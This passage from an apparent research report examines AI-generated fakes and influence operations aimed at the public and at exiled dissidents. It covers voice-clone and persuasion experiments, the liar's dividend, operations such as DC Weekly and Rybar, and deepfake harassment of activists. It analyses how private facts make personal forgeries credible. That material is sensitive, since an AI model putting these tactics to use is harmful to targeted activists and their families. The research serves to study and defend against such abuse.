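The 59 per cent for the clones is only ten points below the 69 per cent for two genuine recordings of the same person. The genuine recordings did not score higher because people sound different from one day to the next, and listeners who do not know a voice often take two recordings of it for two people. The clones scored about three-quarters of the way from a stranger's voice to the speaker's own.

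The clones also varied a great deal. Some convinced nearly everyone, while for about a quarter of them most listeners heard a different person.

Most listeners did not recognise the voice in the main recording, failing to name the speaker in 78 per cent of judgements even with four names to choose from. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also used unfamiliar voices, cautions that partners and friends remember someone's voice much better and may be harder to convince.

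The little evidence from listeners who did know the speaker supports this. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants heard an animated character speak in the cloned voice of someone they knew. They often recognised the person but also mentioned ways the voice sounded off. The character's stiff face bothered them too, which may have made them more critical of the voice. A friend who gets a call from a familiar number might notice the same oddities and blame them on a cold or a bad line.

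### Fitting a message to its reader

The FBI's most effective letters exploited what their readers already feared or wanted. Experiments on personalised persuasion test a weaker version of this tactic, in which a model is given a few facts about the person it is meant to persuade.

The best-known result comes from a 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that its odds of persuasion were 81.2 per cent higher than those of a persuader without personal data, enough to turn an even chance into about 64 per cent. The persuaders without the data were human, so the figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it personal data.

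Such experiments use little information about each participant. *Successive Training Stages* asked participants for their age, gender, education, ethnicity, job status and political position, and for one value that mattered to them. A police force could find most of this on social media.

Tailoring messages to each reader may not add much. *Sensed but Not Told* reports that other large studies found that targeting added little to a strong message written for everyone. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that models wrote better donation appeals than people did at every level of personalisation, so their advantage there did not depend on knowing the donor. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say that models and humans differ overall in persuasiveness.

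The amount of information in an argument seems to matter more than knowing the reader's age or job. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) analysed 91,000 political conversations between people and AI models. Models told to argue with plenty of information were 27 per cent more persuasive than models given a basic instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. The link between information and persuasion was strong on average, but the estimate was very uncertain.

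Details persuade strangers partly because strangers cannot easily contradict them. A model can invent any number of details about a dissident for readers who have never met the person. The same details would be risky in a letter to the dissident's sister, who might know that several were false.

None of these experiments tests how secret police used private facts. A form could have recorded that the reader of the FBI Richmond office's letter was married and that her husband belonged to the Klan, but the letter drew its force from her new refrigerator and the first name of a supposed mistress. The experiments also measure opinions on public issues or gifts to charity, while the forgers wanted someone to believe something specific about a person they loved or worked with. No ethics board would let a researcher send a wife false evidence of adultery, so evidence on the use of private facts will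 continue to come mainly from archives and victims.

### Calling true evidence fake

Fakes can deceive people, but they also make it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this second danger the liar's dividend, and they expect it to grow as the public learns how realistic fakes have become, according to the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*.

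Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw the politician dismiss the report as false, either by stressing that nobody can tell what is true any more or by accusing political opponents of spreading lies.

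Both versions of the claim that a report was fake helped against written reports, more than apologising or not responding did, and they helped among supporters of both parties. The claims were largely ineffective against video. They did not lower people's general trust in the media in either case.

These surveys ran from 2020 to 2022, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence. People now have more reason to doubt what they see. Participants also already knew some of the videos, which may have made those videos harder to deny.

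A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine clips of two little-known American politicians slurring their words. A caption said the politician was allegedly drunk. Half the participants read a statement calling the clip a deepfake, and the other half read an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against about 3.0 after the apology. They were also more likely to think the clip had been manipulated.

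The dividend may be smaller than it looks, because the experiment compared lying with apologizing. An apology admits that the politician was drunk, so it could have lowered the ratings by itself, and the experiment had no group that read nothing. In the researchers' own analysis, only about a sixth of the difference in ratings came through participants' belief that the clip was fake, which also suggests a smaller dividend. The experiment shows that lying can lead to better ratings than confessing, at least for an unknown politician and a small, young audience. This is consistent with the earlier finding that lying about a video is hardly better than saying nothing.

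### Labels on real and fake confessions

Someone other than the accused can also call a video fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in total. Two used a clip of a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admitting that he took a bribe. The third used a fictional vegan influencer admitting to her followers that she ate meat. Each video had a real version, filmed with an actor, and a deepfake version made from the same script. Some participants first read a warning, true or false, that their video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake".

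The table shows how many participants in the second and third experiments thought the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Labelled a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Meat, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Meat, real | 83.3% | 78.9% |

Without a warning, participants believed the deepfakes about as often as the real videos. Correctly labelling a deepfake helped the innocent person a good deal, but around half of the participants still relied on the confession, many of them while accepting that the video was fake. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who saw a labelled deepfake and agreed that it was fake, 28 still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. Some participants may have treated the warning as part of the story, since the whole scenario was fictional. But Kathleen Cleaver described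 something similar among the exiled Panthers, who suspected that letters were forged and still could not set them aside.

A false label on a real video also lowered belief, though by less. Belief fell by about 24 percentage points in the bribe experiment, and by so little in the meat experiment that the drop could be due to chance. This is mildly good news, because the labels helped people who were telling the truth more than people who were lying.

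The advantage may not last. Most participants who called a deepfake fake cited something in the picture, such as a visual defect, and far fewer mentioned the warning. As generators improve, viewers will find fewer defects, and true and false labels will look equally plausible.

Some participants in the bribe experiment read only a vague warning that deepfakes exist. They were no more likely to think that their video was fake, but they were less sure of the official's guilt, even when the video was real. A government could therefore try to protect itself from leaked footage with an entirely truthful public campaign about the dangers of deepfakes.

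### How doubt helps and harms activists

Doubt can protect someone the police are smearing. If Wałęsa's doctored tape came out today, his supporters could call it a deepfake, and many people with no opinion of him would find that believable. Doubt also weakens real compromising material. If the police threaten an activist with genuine photographs of an affair, the activist can plan to say they are fake, as long as the spouse has no other reason for suspicion.

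Police can use the same doubt to dismiss footage filmed by activists. An officer who appears in a real video of a beating can claim that it was generated. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a state that responds to footage of mistreated detainees by calling the images fabricated. Even if the judges do not believe the state, the prosecution may have to spend months proving where a file came from, and the witness who filmed it may have to come forward.

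Governments have better means of proving their case than activists do. A government has forensic laboratories and broadcasters, and it often controls the place where the events happened, so it can refuse access to anyone who wants to compare the footage with the site. Activists often need to hide who was filming, which removes the best evidence that the footage is genuine. An activist who proves that a video is fake still has to inform everyone who saw it.

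People's existing views of each side may affect whether they believe a recording more than any analysis of the file does. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording that he said was of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, talking to his deputy chief of operations. The presenter accused the general of ordering an attack on civilians. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the replies and found that only 10.3 per cent mentioned AI. People generally distrusted the post, but mostly because it clashed with their politics or because of who had posted it. Some believed the recording and rejected only the presenter's account of it.

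People who reply to a post are not a representative sample of the public, and many readers may have had doubts they did not write down. But if audiences generally judge this way, an activist whom the public already distrusts gains little from exposing a forgery, and a trusted general loses little when real footage appears. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues suggest that some people can be persuaded, since a politician who called a damaging report fake gained support in both parties.

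### Strangers and spouses

Most participants in these studies judged people they had never met. The readers of past forgeries included a husband in St Louis, a parish in Pankow and the Panther exiles in Algiers, who could check a message against years of knowledge. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a research review, lists familiarity with the person shown among the factors that affect detection. The experiments therefore probably overstate how easily a forgery would fool someone close to the target.

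It also errs in the other direction, because participants know that some of what they see is fake, usually about half, and their only task is to look for flaws. Someone who opens a letter at breakfast has no such warning. That person may also have suspected a spouse for months, as the husbands in St Louis and Pankow had, and an experiment with strangers cannot reproduce that. These errors do not cancel out neatly, because a wife with no doubts about her husband would be harder to fool than the figures suggest, and a jealous one could be much easier to fool.

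Researchers could measure part of this without harming anyone. They could recruit pairs of friends, clone one friend's voice or train a model on their messages with that friend's consent, and ask the other to pick out the fakes. Half of the fakes could mention something only the two friends knew. Comparing detection rates for the two halves would show how much a private fact makes up for an imperfect imitation, which matters because a stolen phone can give a forger such facts.

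The experiments suggest that models can now make fakes that mostly look and sound plausible to strangers. People hardly notice when text is machine-written, mistake a clone of an unfamiliar voice for the speaker almost as often as they recognize a genuine recording, and miss nearly half of short, silent fake videos. Detection software would often not help them. Pictures from current generators can still look too perfect, and authorship software usually rejects an imitated style. These faults matter to an investigator but seldom to someone scrolling through a feed.

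Imitating a person's voice or style well enough to fool those close to them is only a partly solved problem, and the evidence is thin. Friends seem to notice when a cloned voice sounds wrong, but nobody has shown how often they would act on that suspicion during an upsetting call.

The experiments give no evidence that models can produce content this audience would find plausible. The models worked from demographic data, old reviews or 12 seconds of speech, none of which contains the kind of fact that made the FBI's letters credible. Such facts may become more valuable as imitation gets easier. Once people know that anyone can copy a voice, a careful listener will ask the caller something that only the real friend should be able to answer. A forger who has read the two friends' messages will be able to answer some of those questions.

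## AI in working influence campaigns, from measured output and reach

An experiment can show that readers find AI-written articles persuasive, but not whether a propagandist who adopts AI publishes more or reaches more people. Researchers can measure that only if a real operation switches to AI and leaves enough dated material to compare its output and reach before and after. So far, the operations studied this way have been campaigns aimed at the public.

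### A fake American newspaper

DC Weekly looked like an American news site. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation with invented journalists. It carried more than a dozen made-up stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of the other articles were ordinary news, which made the site look real.

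Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied what changed when the operators began using AI. They downloaded the site's posts before the exposure and analysed the 22,889 that appeared between April and November 2023, about 94 a day. They dated the switch to AI to 20 September. Until then the operators had copied every article word for word from a few other sites, mainly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, sometimes replacing the source's name with their own. From that day the wording was new, and searches for snippets found no matches. But many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere the same day. One article from the first day contained the note "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

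Other notes that the operators forgot to delete show that they asked the model for a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO, and for articles that favoured Republicans. They also had it score news stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaks of this kind, and passages repeated across texts, to show that a language model wrote another collection of propaganda articles.

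After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped in the two months before, so Wack and colleagues made a more cautious comparison, with the busier period before the drop. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

The old method of copying and pasting already took only a minute or two per article. But the operators lacked text with the right slant, because only a few sites published articles they could use unchanged. With a model, they could have a Fox News report or a Russian state media article translated, if necessary, and rewritten to suit them. They had apparently done without this kind of skilled labour before.

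Earlier Russian operations had paid people to do that work. In 2016, about 400 people at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly, a single site, averaged over 650 articles a week. The comparison is loose because outsiders don't know how many people ran DC Weekly, and the agency's staff also invented personas and wrote original posts.

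### Range and persuasiveness

Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects after the switch. They used a program that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates each topic's share of each article. From these shares they calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch, and it also rose each time they repeated the analysis with a different number of topics, from 4 to 48. If the logarithms are natural, an article that is 92 per cent about one topic and 8 per cent about another scores about 0.28, and a split of 83 to 17 scores about 0.46.

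This is a poor measure of the site's range because it averages how mixed each article is. A newspaper with a thousand articles on a thousand different subjects would score zero if each kept to its subject. The longer list of sources is better evidence of range. A second program rated how strongly each article concerned a given subject. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, but the increase remained after the researchers allowed for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators wanted more articles about guns or the model's scoring favoured them.

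Wack and colleagues tested persuasiveness by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods moved readers towards the author's view. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So a 2023 model's rewrites were about as persuasive as the partisan articles the operators had been copying. Current models write better, but the experiment could not show whether better writing attracts more readers, because participants were given the articles to read. The study also did not measure how many people visited the site before or after the switch.

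The study therefore shows that AI saved labour, but not that it improved distribution. Even so, an outlet that takes little labour to run helps with distribution because a forger doesn't have to find a publisher. The KGB needed a small West German magazine to publish its forged confession by Solzhenitsyn, whereas the operators of DC Weekly made their own outlet and filled it every day. After DC Weekly was exposed, they quickly set up similar sites posing as news outlets in other American cities. Each site still needed real people to repeat its stories.

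### Why creators in India held back

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda*, a separate study with almost the same title. The Taiwanese interviewees were mostly people who track and counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers and officials. In India the researchers also interviewed influencers, consultants and advertisers who made political content.

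Most interviewees had expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes but saw few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, for example by drawing a candidate in a cartoon style. AI helped them more in other ways. A consultant from northern India could work anywhere in the country because local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him. In Taiwan, the founder of an AI laboratory noticed accounts that argued on a local forum while also arguing about American politics in good English. Chinese operators had often given themselves away by incorrectly converting mainland characters into Taiwanese ones, and AI removes that clue.

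Indian operators still paid people to post because labour was cheap, but they used a model to vary the wording. An influencer explained that fact-checkers notice a paid campaign when its captions are alike.

The Indian creators said they avoided deceptive deepfakes because they feared prosecution and the loss of a reputation that earned them money. Fact-checkers saw use of one voice-cloning service fall after it began charging a dollar a month, since payment identified the user. The creators had reason to appear scrupulous to researchers, but the fall in use supports their account.

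Daepp and colleagues did not find that fear of prosecution or of losing a reputation restrained states. A secret police force does not expect prosecution in its own courts, and its fake accounts have no reputation to lose. The shortage of deepfakes in these elections is therefore weak evidence about how such a force would treat a dissident. States did face one constraint, because a fake had to fit what people already knew. The head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center dismissed a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party because a real endorsement would have been international news. Nobody would expect the *New York Times* to cover a local activist's private conversation, so a lack of coverage would not expose a fake one.

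### One prompt, six accounts

OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in several languages. Some posts appeared under Rybar's name, and others on accounts with no declared connection to it. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account.

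| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Followers of the account that posted it | Over 600,000 | 827 |

OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference better than the use of AI did. The comparison is useful because one model wrote all the tweets in response to one request. However, the wording differed, and OpenAI gives follower counts only for the two extremes. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and received about 2,600 times as many views, so something else helped, perhaps the subject or shares from other accounts.

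Follower counts matter less for reach on TikTok, which shows people videos from accounts they don't follow. OpenAI (2025) measured the reach of "Newstop Africa", another Russian operation. Its X account had 172 followers, and no post had more than four retweets. Its TikTok channel, which used an AI newsreader, had about 1,900 followers. One video there drew 63,300 views, while another drew 87. Faster production can increase reach somewhat on such platforms, because each extra video is another chance of a hit. The extra reach may not achieve much, since OpenAI found no sign that the operation's YouTube videos, which averaged 5,100 views, had any wider effect.

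One Rybar user also asked ChatGPT to work on sales pitches for covert campaigns in Africa. The services included managed X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. A proposal for an election interference team also included local agents and large events. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year.

The Growth Lab's first clue that an input was scarce was its price. Most of the items in these pitches were ways of reaching people, and only one, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website, was mainly writing. OpenAI does not break down the cost and found no sign of the activity on the ground, so the pitches show what a seller hoped to charge for but are not evidence that anyone bought it.

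### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can seldom find out what readers believed, so they often rate an operation by how far its material travelled. Ben Nimmo, then at the research company Graphika, designed the Breakout Scale for this purpose. Brookings published the scale in 2020 and explains that analysts can use it without measuring any change in people's behaviour.

| Category | How far the material travelled |
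|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent figures, who repeat it |
| 6 | A policy response, concrete action or a call for violence |

OpenAI put a set of Chinese posts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, in the lowest category. It placed Rybar at the top of Category 3. Two operations with tiny followings ranked higher, at the low end of Category 4, because news sites had published their articles.

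One of those operations published articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 of them but no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. The ChatGPT user who produced the articles passed on a manager's detailed edits in Russian, so people were still checking the work. The largest of the operation's Facebook pages that OpenAI describes had about 3,000 followers. The other operation defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites ran some of its articles.

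By this scale, an article that a few hundred people read on a regional site ranks above a tweet with 150,000 views. That makes some sense for forgeries, because the site lends its credibility to whatever it prints, as gossip columnists did for the FBI. OpenAI could not determine how these articles got past the editors.

Another pro-Russian campaign tried hard to get the attention of such editors. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, it sent up to 170,000 emails with links to AI-made fakes to about 240 recipients from September 2024, roughly 700 each. The senders had plenty of material but lacked a credible outlet for it, so they wanted a real news organization to publish the fakes, even with the word "FAKE" across them.

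### What GoLaxy offered

GoLaxy is a Beijing company, founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, that sells software for monitoring public opinion. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to what appeared to be 399 pages of the company's internal documents. They describe a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which collects a person's social media posts and builds a psychological profile from them. A language model then writes messages suited to that person in the voice of an invented user, and adapts them to the replies.

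The files include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. According to the Taipei Times (2026), a Taiwanese database lists politicians' parties, careers, birthplaces, homes, education and religion. A campaign aimed at the public could use such details, but most are published biographical facts that would not help much with a letter to a politician's wife.

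It is much less clear what GoLaxy has done with the product. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote that the company was already running such operations. Axios could not verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*), and GoLaxy denied the claims. Parts of its website, including a section on its government relationships, disappeared after the *New York Times* asked for comment. The company may have wanted to hide its clients, but the deletions do not show what it did for them.

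According to Axios, GoLaxy built its personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model and allegedly used them before Taiwan's 2024 election and to answer critics of Hong Kong's 2020 security law. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, so any work GoLaxy did on those occasions must have used older tools. The documents may therefore present earlier, simpler work alongside a newer product.

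Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, notes that researchers who examined the fake accounts named in the files found them at an early stage, not yet running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing, and most Chinese commenting software was used to manage human commentators.

Ohlberg's account of the market is firmer evidence about staffing. In 2016 a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to online criticism. Courts, hospitals, tax offices and police bureaus now buy monitoring services from many competing firms. Even minor cities want their contractors to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts there. Domestic commentators are plentiful, but few staff can write well in foreign languages, and she expects generative AI to ease this shortage. That would help campaigns against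 exiles and foreign publics most.

Computing power may be scarce too. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines leaked files from Geedge Networks, another firm with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its researchers were exploring language models that could build profiles from intercepted internet traffic and location data. In 2024 they discussed a shortage of advanced chips and then turned to less demanding methods, which Benson and Goldstein attribute to American export controls. Analysing a whole population's traffic takes far more computing power than writing comments, so this shortage would limit finding targets more than writing messages to them.

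### The argument that supply was never short

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, because more false material can spread further only if people want more than they can already find, and the evidence suggests they don't. Falsehoods are already abundant and usually free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small, active minority, mostly strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, does most of the reading. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that readers' circumstances matter more than supply.

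People's limited attention also restricts what AI can add, because a post has no effect until someone sees it. Better quality would not help much either, because people who want a particular story care little about its details, and most others rarely see such material. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that the appeal of false content would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to shift the balance toward falsehood. Forgers could already use Photoshop, and fact-checkers struggle more with real pictures taken out of context than with fakes. Personalised messages are still limited by the cost of reaching people, and targeted political advertising has small effects.

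The argument has held up well for public campaigns. Models have improved greatly since 2023, yet the Chinese police operators' posts still drew almost no engagement. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found the same minimal response to mass-produced AI content in several other operations. Fortune (2026) describes a partial exception, in which Russian-linked ChatGPT users built Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each for a supposed research institute, though posts from their individual accounts drew few views.

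### Where the argument does not reach

Simon and colleagues wrote about what the general public reads, mainly in rich democracies with competitive media, and they acknowledge that the effects could be worse elsewhere. A state that controls the main news outlets can show a forgery to people who weren't looking for it, as Polish television did with Wałęsa's conversation with his brother. Viewers may still not believe it.

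For a narrow audience, only the half of the argument about demand holds. Demand still matters, because the FBI's letter to the husband in St Louis was aimed at a man who already suspected his wife. But a husband who opens a letter addressed to him will read it, so the forger does not have to compete for attention. The number of adultery rumours in circulation is also irrelevant, because he had no letters about his own wife until an agent wrote one.

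In a footnote, Simon and colleagues set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots might form relationships with many people and then mislead them. Criminals have since done something close to this. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used paid advertisements to send Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The men then moved to Telegram, where the scammers used both human operators and automated messages. The scammers' records suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Police could use the same arrangement to befriend exiles under false identities.

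The total amount of false material may stay the same while more organisations become able to produce it. An investigator at the detection firm Alethea told Axios that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more companies to sell influence services. A small state with no staff who write good French or English could hire one of them. A public campaign would probably fail like the others, but the state could also pursue a few exiles in their own languages, which it could not have done before.

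Such a state could buy distribution too. Daepp and colleagues describe a grey market in which Indian campaigns hire influencers and pay content farms for posts. The quality varies, and one buyer discovered that the accounts commenting on her behalf had previously supported the party she opposed. OpenAI found that a Facebook page in the Godsin operation, "Kenya Watchtower", had once been called "Farmtown5", which suggests the operators acquired it from someone else. For buyers like these, distribution is limited mainly by money, so spending less on writing leaves more for distribution.

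### Messages sent to one person

The FBI's letter to the husband in St Louis would barely register on the Breakout Scale, because one person read it and it never reached a platform. Yet the FBI claimed that the letter had helped to end a marriage. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly argues that the scale works for operations that seek to go viral but not for those that don't need wide exposure. It cites an April 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic on a firm that ran fake personas for clients and aimed to build relationships. Anthropic called for new ways to measure such work. EU DisinfoLab compared six frameworks for assessing disinformation and found that most of them don't clearly separate the harm a campaign causes from the harm its reach implies.

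The closest OpenAI came to observing a private approach was when a group of users, probably in China, drafted emails offering American state officials and policy analysts paid consulting work for a company called Nimbus Hub. One user uploaded screenshots of an intended recipient's LinkedIn profile so that the model could tailor the email. A user also asked how to install software that swaps faces in live video. OpenAI saw the drafts but could not establish whether anyone sent the emails or replied to them.

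Nobody can study privately sent forgeries the way Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, where every article was dated and public. If a police force used a model to write to the spouses of forty activists, researchers would have no website to download and no view counts to compare. The AI company might have the prompts, and the email or messaging company might have the delivery records, but neither would know whether a spouse believed the message. The low engagement figures for public campaigns therefore don't measure how often states send forgeries privately or how well those forgeries work.

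## Deepfakes and harassment, from the people targeted

Outsiders cannot count the messages a forger sends privately, but the target can often describe what arrived, who else received it and what happened next. Targets seldom know who sent the material, though, and journalists mostly hear from those willing to talk. Most of the targets' recent accounts come from women and concern fake sexual images.

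### Rana Ayyub in 2018

In 2018 Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in Mumbai, publicly criticised India's ruling party, the BJP. Soon afterwards someone warned her on WhatsApp that something very disturbing was coming and asked her not to react. The warning was about a pornographic video with her face edited into it. She told The World (2019), an American radio programme, that she froze and could not watch more than three or four frames.

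For weeks, people on Twitter posted screenshots from the video. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, attackers also published her personal information. The person who sent her the video was reportedly from the BJP, but the message reads like an attempt to alert her, and the sender may not have made the video.

Ayyub kept reporting. After a later round of deepfakes, Clarion India quoted her asking how anyone could shame "a woman who refuses to give up". The Committee to Protect Journalists called on the Indian government to hold the attackers responsible.

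### Chinese-language commentators in Canada

Canada's Rapid Response Mechanism, a foreign ministry unit that monitors covert campaigns by foreign states, found that operators had been attacking ten Mandarin-speaking people in Canada since 31 August 2024. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’* attributes the campaign to Spamouflage, a network of fake and hijacked accounts that technology companies have linked to the Chinese state.

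The operators targeted one male commentator with AI videos in which he seemed to accuse Canadian politicians of corruption, election bribery and affairs. They posted links to the videos in replies to 65 government accounts, including those of the federal police and the intelligence service. The unit thinks they wanted the authorities to investigate him. But officials noticed obvious distortions in the sound and picture, and the foreign ministry told him he was a target.

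Dozens of accounts posted fake explicit photographs of another commentator. The unit does not name her, but the details match Yao Zhang, a Quebec accountant turned YouTuber, whom The Bureau's *She Exposed Beijing's Secret Police. Now Its AI Porn Deepfakes Smear Her* identifies as a victim of the same network. On 16 September 2024 she warned her followers that fake accounts had copied her name and picture, a tactic the Chinese police operators also used against Hui Bo. Two days later she reported the explicit images. The operators then put her home telephone number, date of birth and passport number on a public website.

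Hardly anyone saw the campaign. It produced more than 5,000 posts, but nearly all of those on X had 30 views or fewer and at most one reaction. Social media companies removed some of the material, but new accounts kept appearing, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second ‘Spamouflage’ campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators* (2025).

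The images and personal details still affected Zhang, who now hides where she lives, according to the CBC interview *‘I don’t know who I can trust,’ says Canadian YouTuber*. She refused to stop broadcasting. In February, Probe International (2026) described her as a critic of the Chinese government with more than 175,000 subscribers.

### Letters to neighbours in Maidenhead

Since at least 2018, an unidentified sender has been writing to the neighbours of Hong Kong government critics who live in Britain. Index on Censorship's *From Hong Kong with hate* (2025) reports that the early letters called the critics enemies of the Chinese people. The letters seldom contained open threats, but they made clear that the sender knew where the critics lived.

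Carmen Lau is a former Hong Kong district councillor who fled to Britain. In December 2024 the Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million, about £100,000, for information leading to her arrest. Two months later her neighbours in Maidenhead, a town west of London, received letters promising them a similar sum for handing her over to the Chinese embassy.

In November 2025 more letters arrived, this time supposedly from Lau herself. According to the Maidenhead Advertiser (2025), they contained fake pictures of her naked or in underwear and invited the reader to visit her home for sex. The envelopes had Macau stamps. The letters went to every flat in her former building and a few homes down the road, according to The Fuller Project's *Digital tech is being used to intimidate women activists beyond national borders*. Lau had moved out earlier that year.

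About half a dozen former neighbours took their letters to the local MP, Joshua Reynolds, who told Lau. They evidently saw the letters as an attack on her, but Lau told The Fuller Project that she felt uneasy about meeting her former neighbours in the street, because "I didn't know who believed the letters were real".

In December Lau told the Maidenhead Advertiser that she was continuing her work, but the Fuller Project describes her as taking a break from work and public life from that month. In April 2026 the Human Rights Foundation (2026) announced that she had written an article for a Norwegian broadcaster and would speak at the Oslo Freedom Forum. If the letters did silence her, they did so for a few months.

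*Hong Kong exiles hit by explicit fake letters* (Hawkins, Abdul and Shepherd, 2025) also describes "lonely housewife" posters sent to people in Australia. The posters falsely advertised sexual services by the wife of Ted Hui, a former Hong Kong legislator (not the Hui Bo whose X account the Chinese police operators attacked). Insider UK's *Exiled Hong Kong Activists Targeted by Explicit Deepfake Campaign in the West* reports that someone emailed a copy to Hui's employer. The address on the poster had no connection to the family. According to Bitter Winter, an online magazine on religious freedom and human rights, the picture was one of the couple's old photographs, so the forger may not have needed AI.

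### Two campaigns in 2026

In May 2026, Laura Harth, the Rome-based campaign director of Safeguard Defenders, disclosed that accounts had been spreading AI-made pornographic images of her. Her group's research had exposed unofficial Chinese police stations abroad. A Brooklyn jury had just convicted a man of acting as an illegal Chinese agent in a case that grew out of that research.

Harth then published the images herself on her employer's website. She told Newsweek that the shame belonged to her attackers and suggested that they explain the pictures to their wives. Once the images were public, nobody could threaten to show them to her colleagues. But her employer was willing to host them, and a journalist with a conservative family or a nervous boss might not be able to do the same.

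In Britain, after Apple Peiqing Ni, the founder of a dissident network, posted about events commemorating the Tiananmen Square massacre, automated accounts repeatedly tagged her on X in AI-made pictures that portrayed her as a promiscuous drug addict. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), the police told her that all she could do was report the posts to X. X's automated system found that the posts did not break its rules. X suspended the account only after the *Guardian* asked about it.

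### How strong the evidence of a state's role is

| Target | Who received the material | Evidence that a state was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Rana Ayyub | Ayyub herself, then Twitter users | Suspected only; the video's makers are unknown |
| Yao Zhang | X users and visitors to a public website | Canadian government assessment, with high confidence |
| Carmen Lau | Former neighbours | Suspected; police could not trace the images |
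| Ted Hui and his wife | His employer and people in Adelaide | Suspected; police reportedly traced the email to a Hong Kong internet address |
| Laura Harth | Social media users | Assessment by her own organisation |
| Apple Peiqing Ni | Ni and other X users | Suspected, from the timing and the automated accounts |
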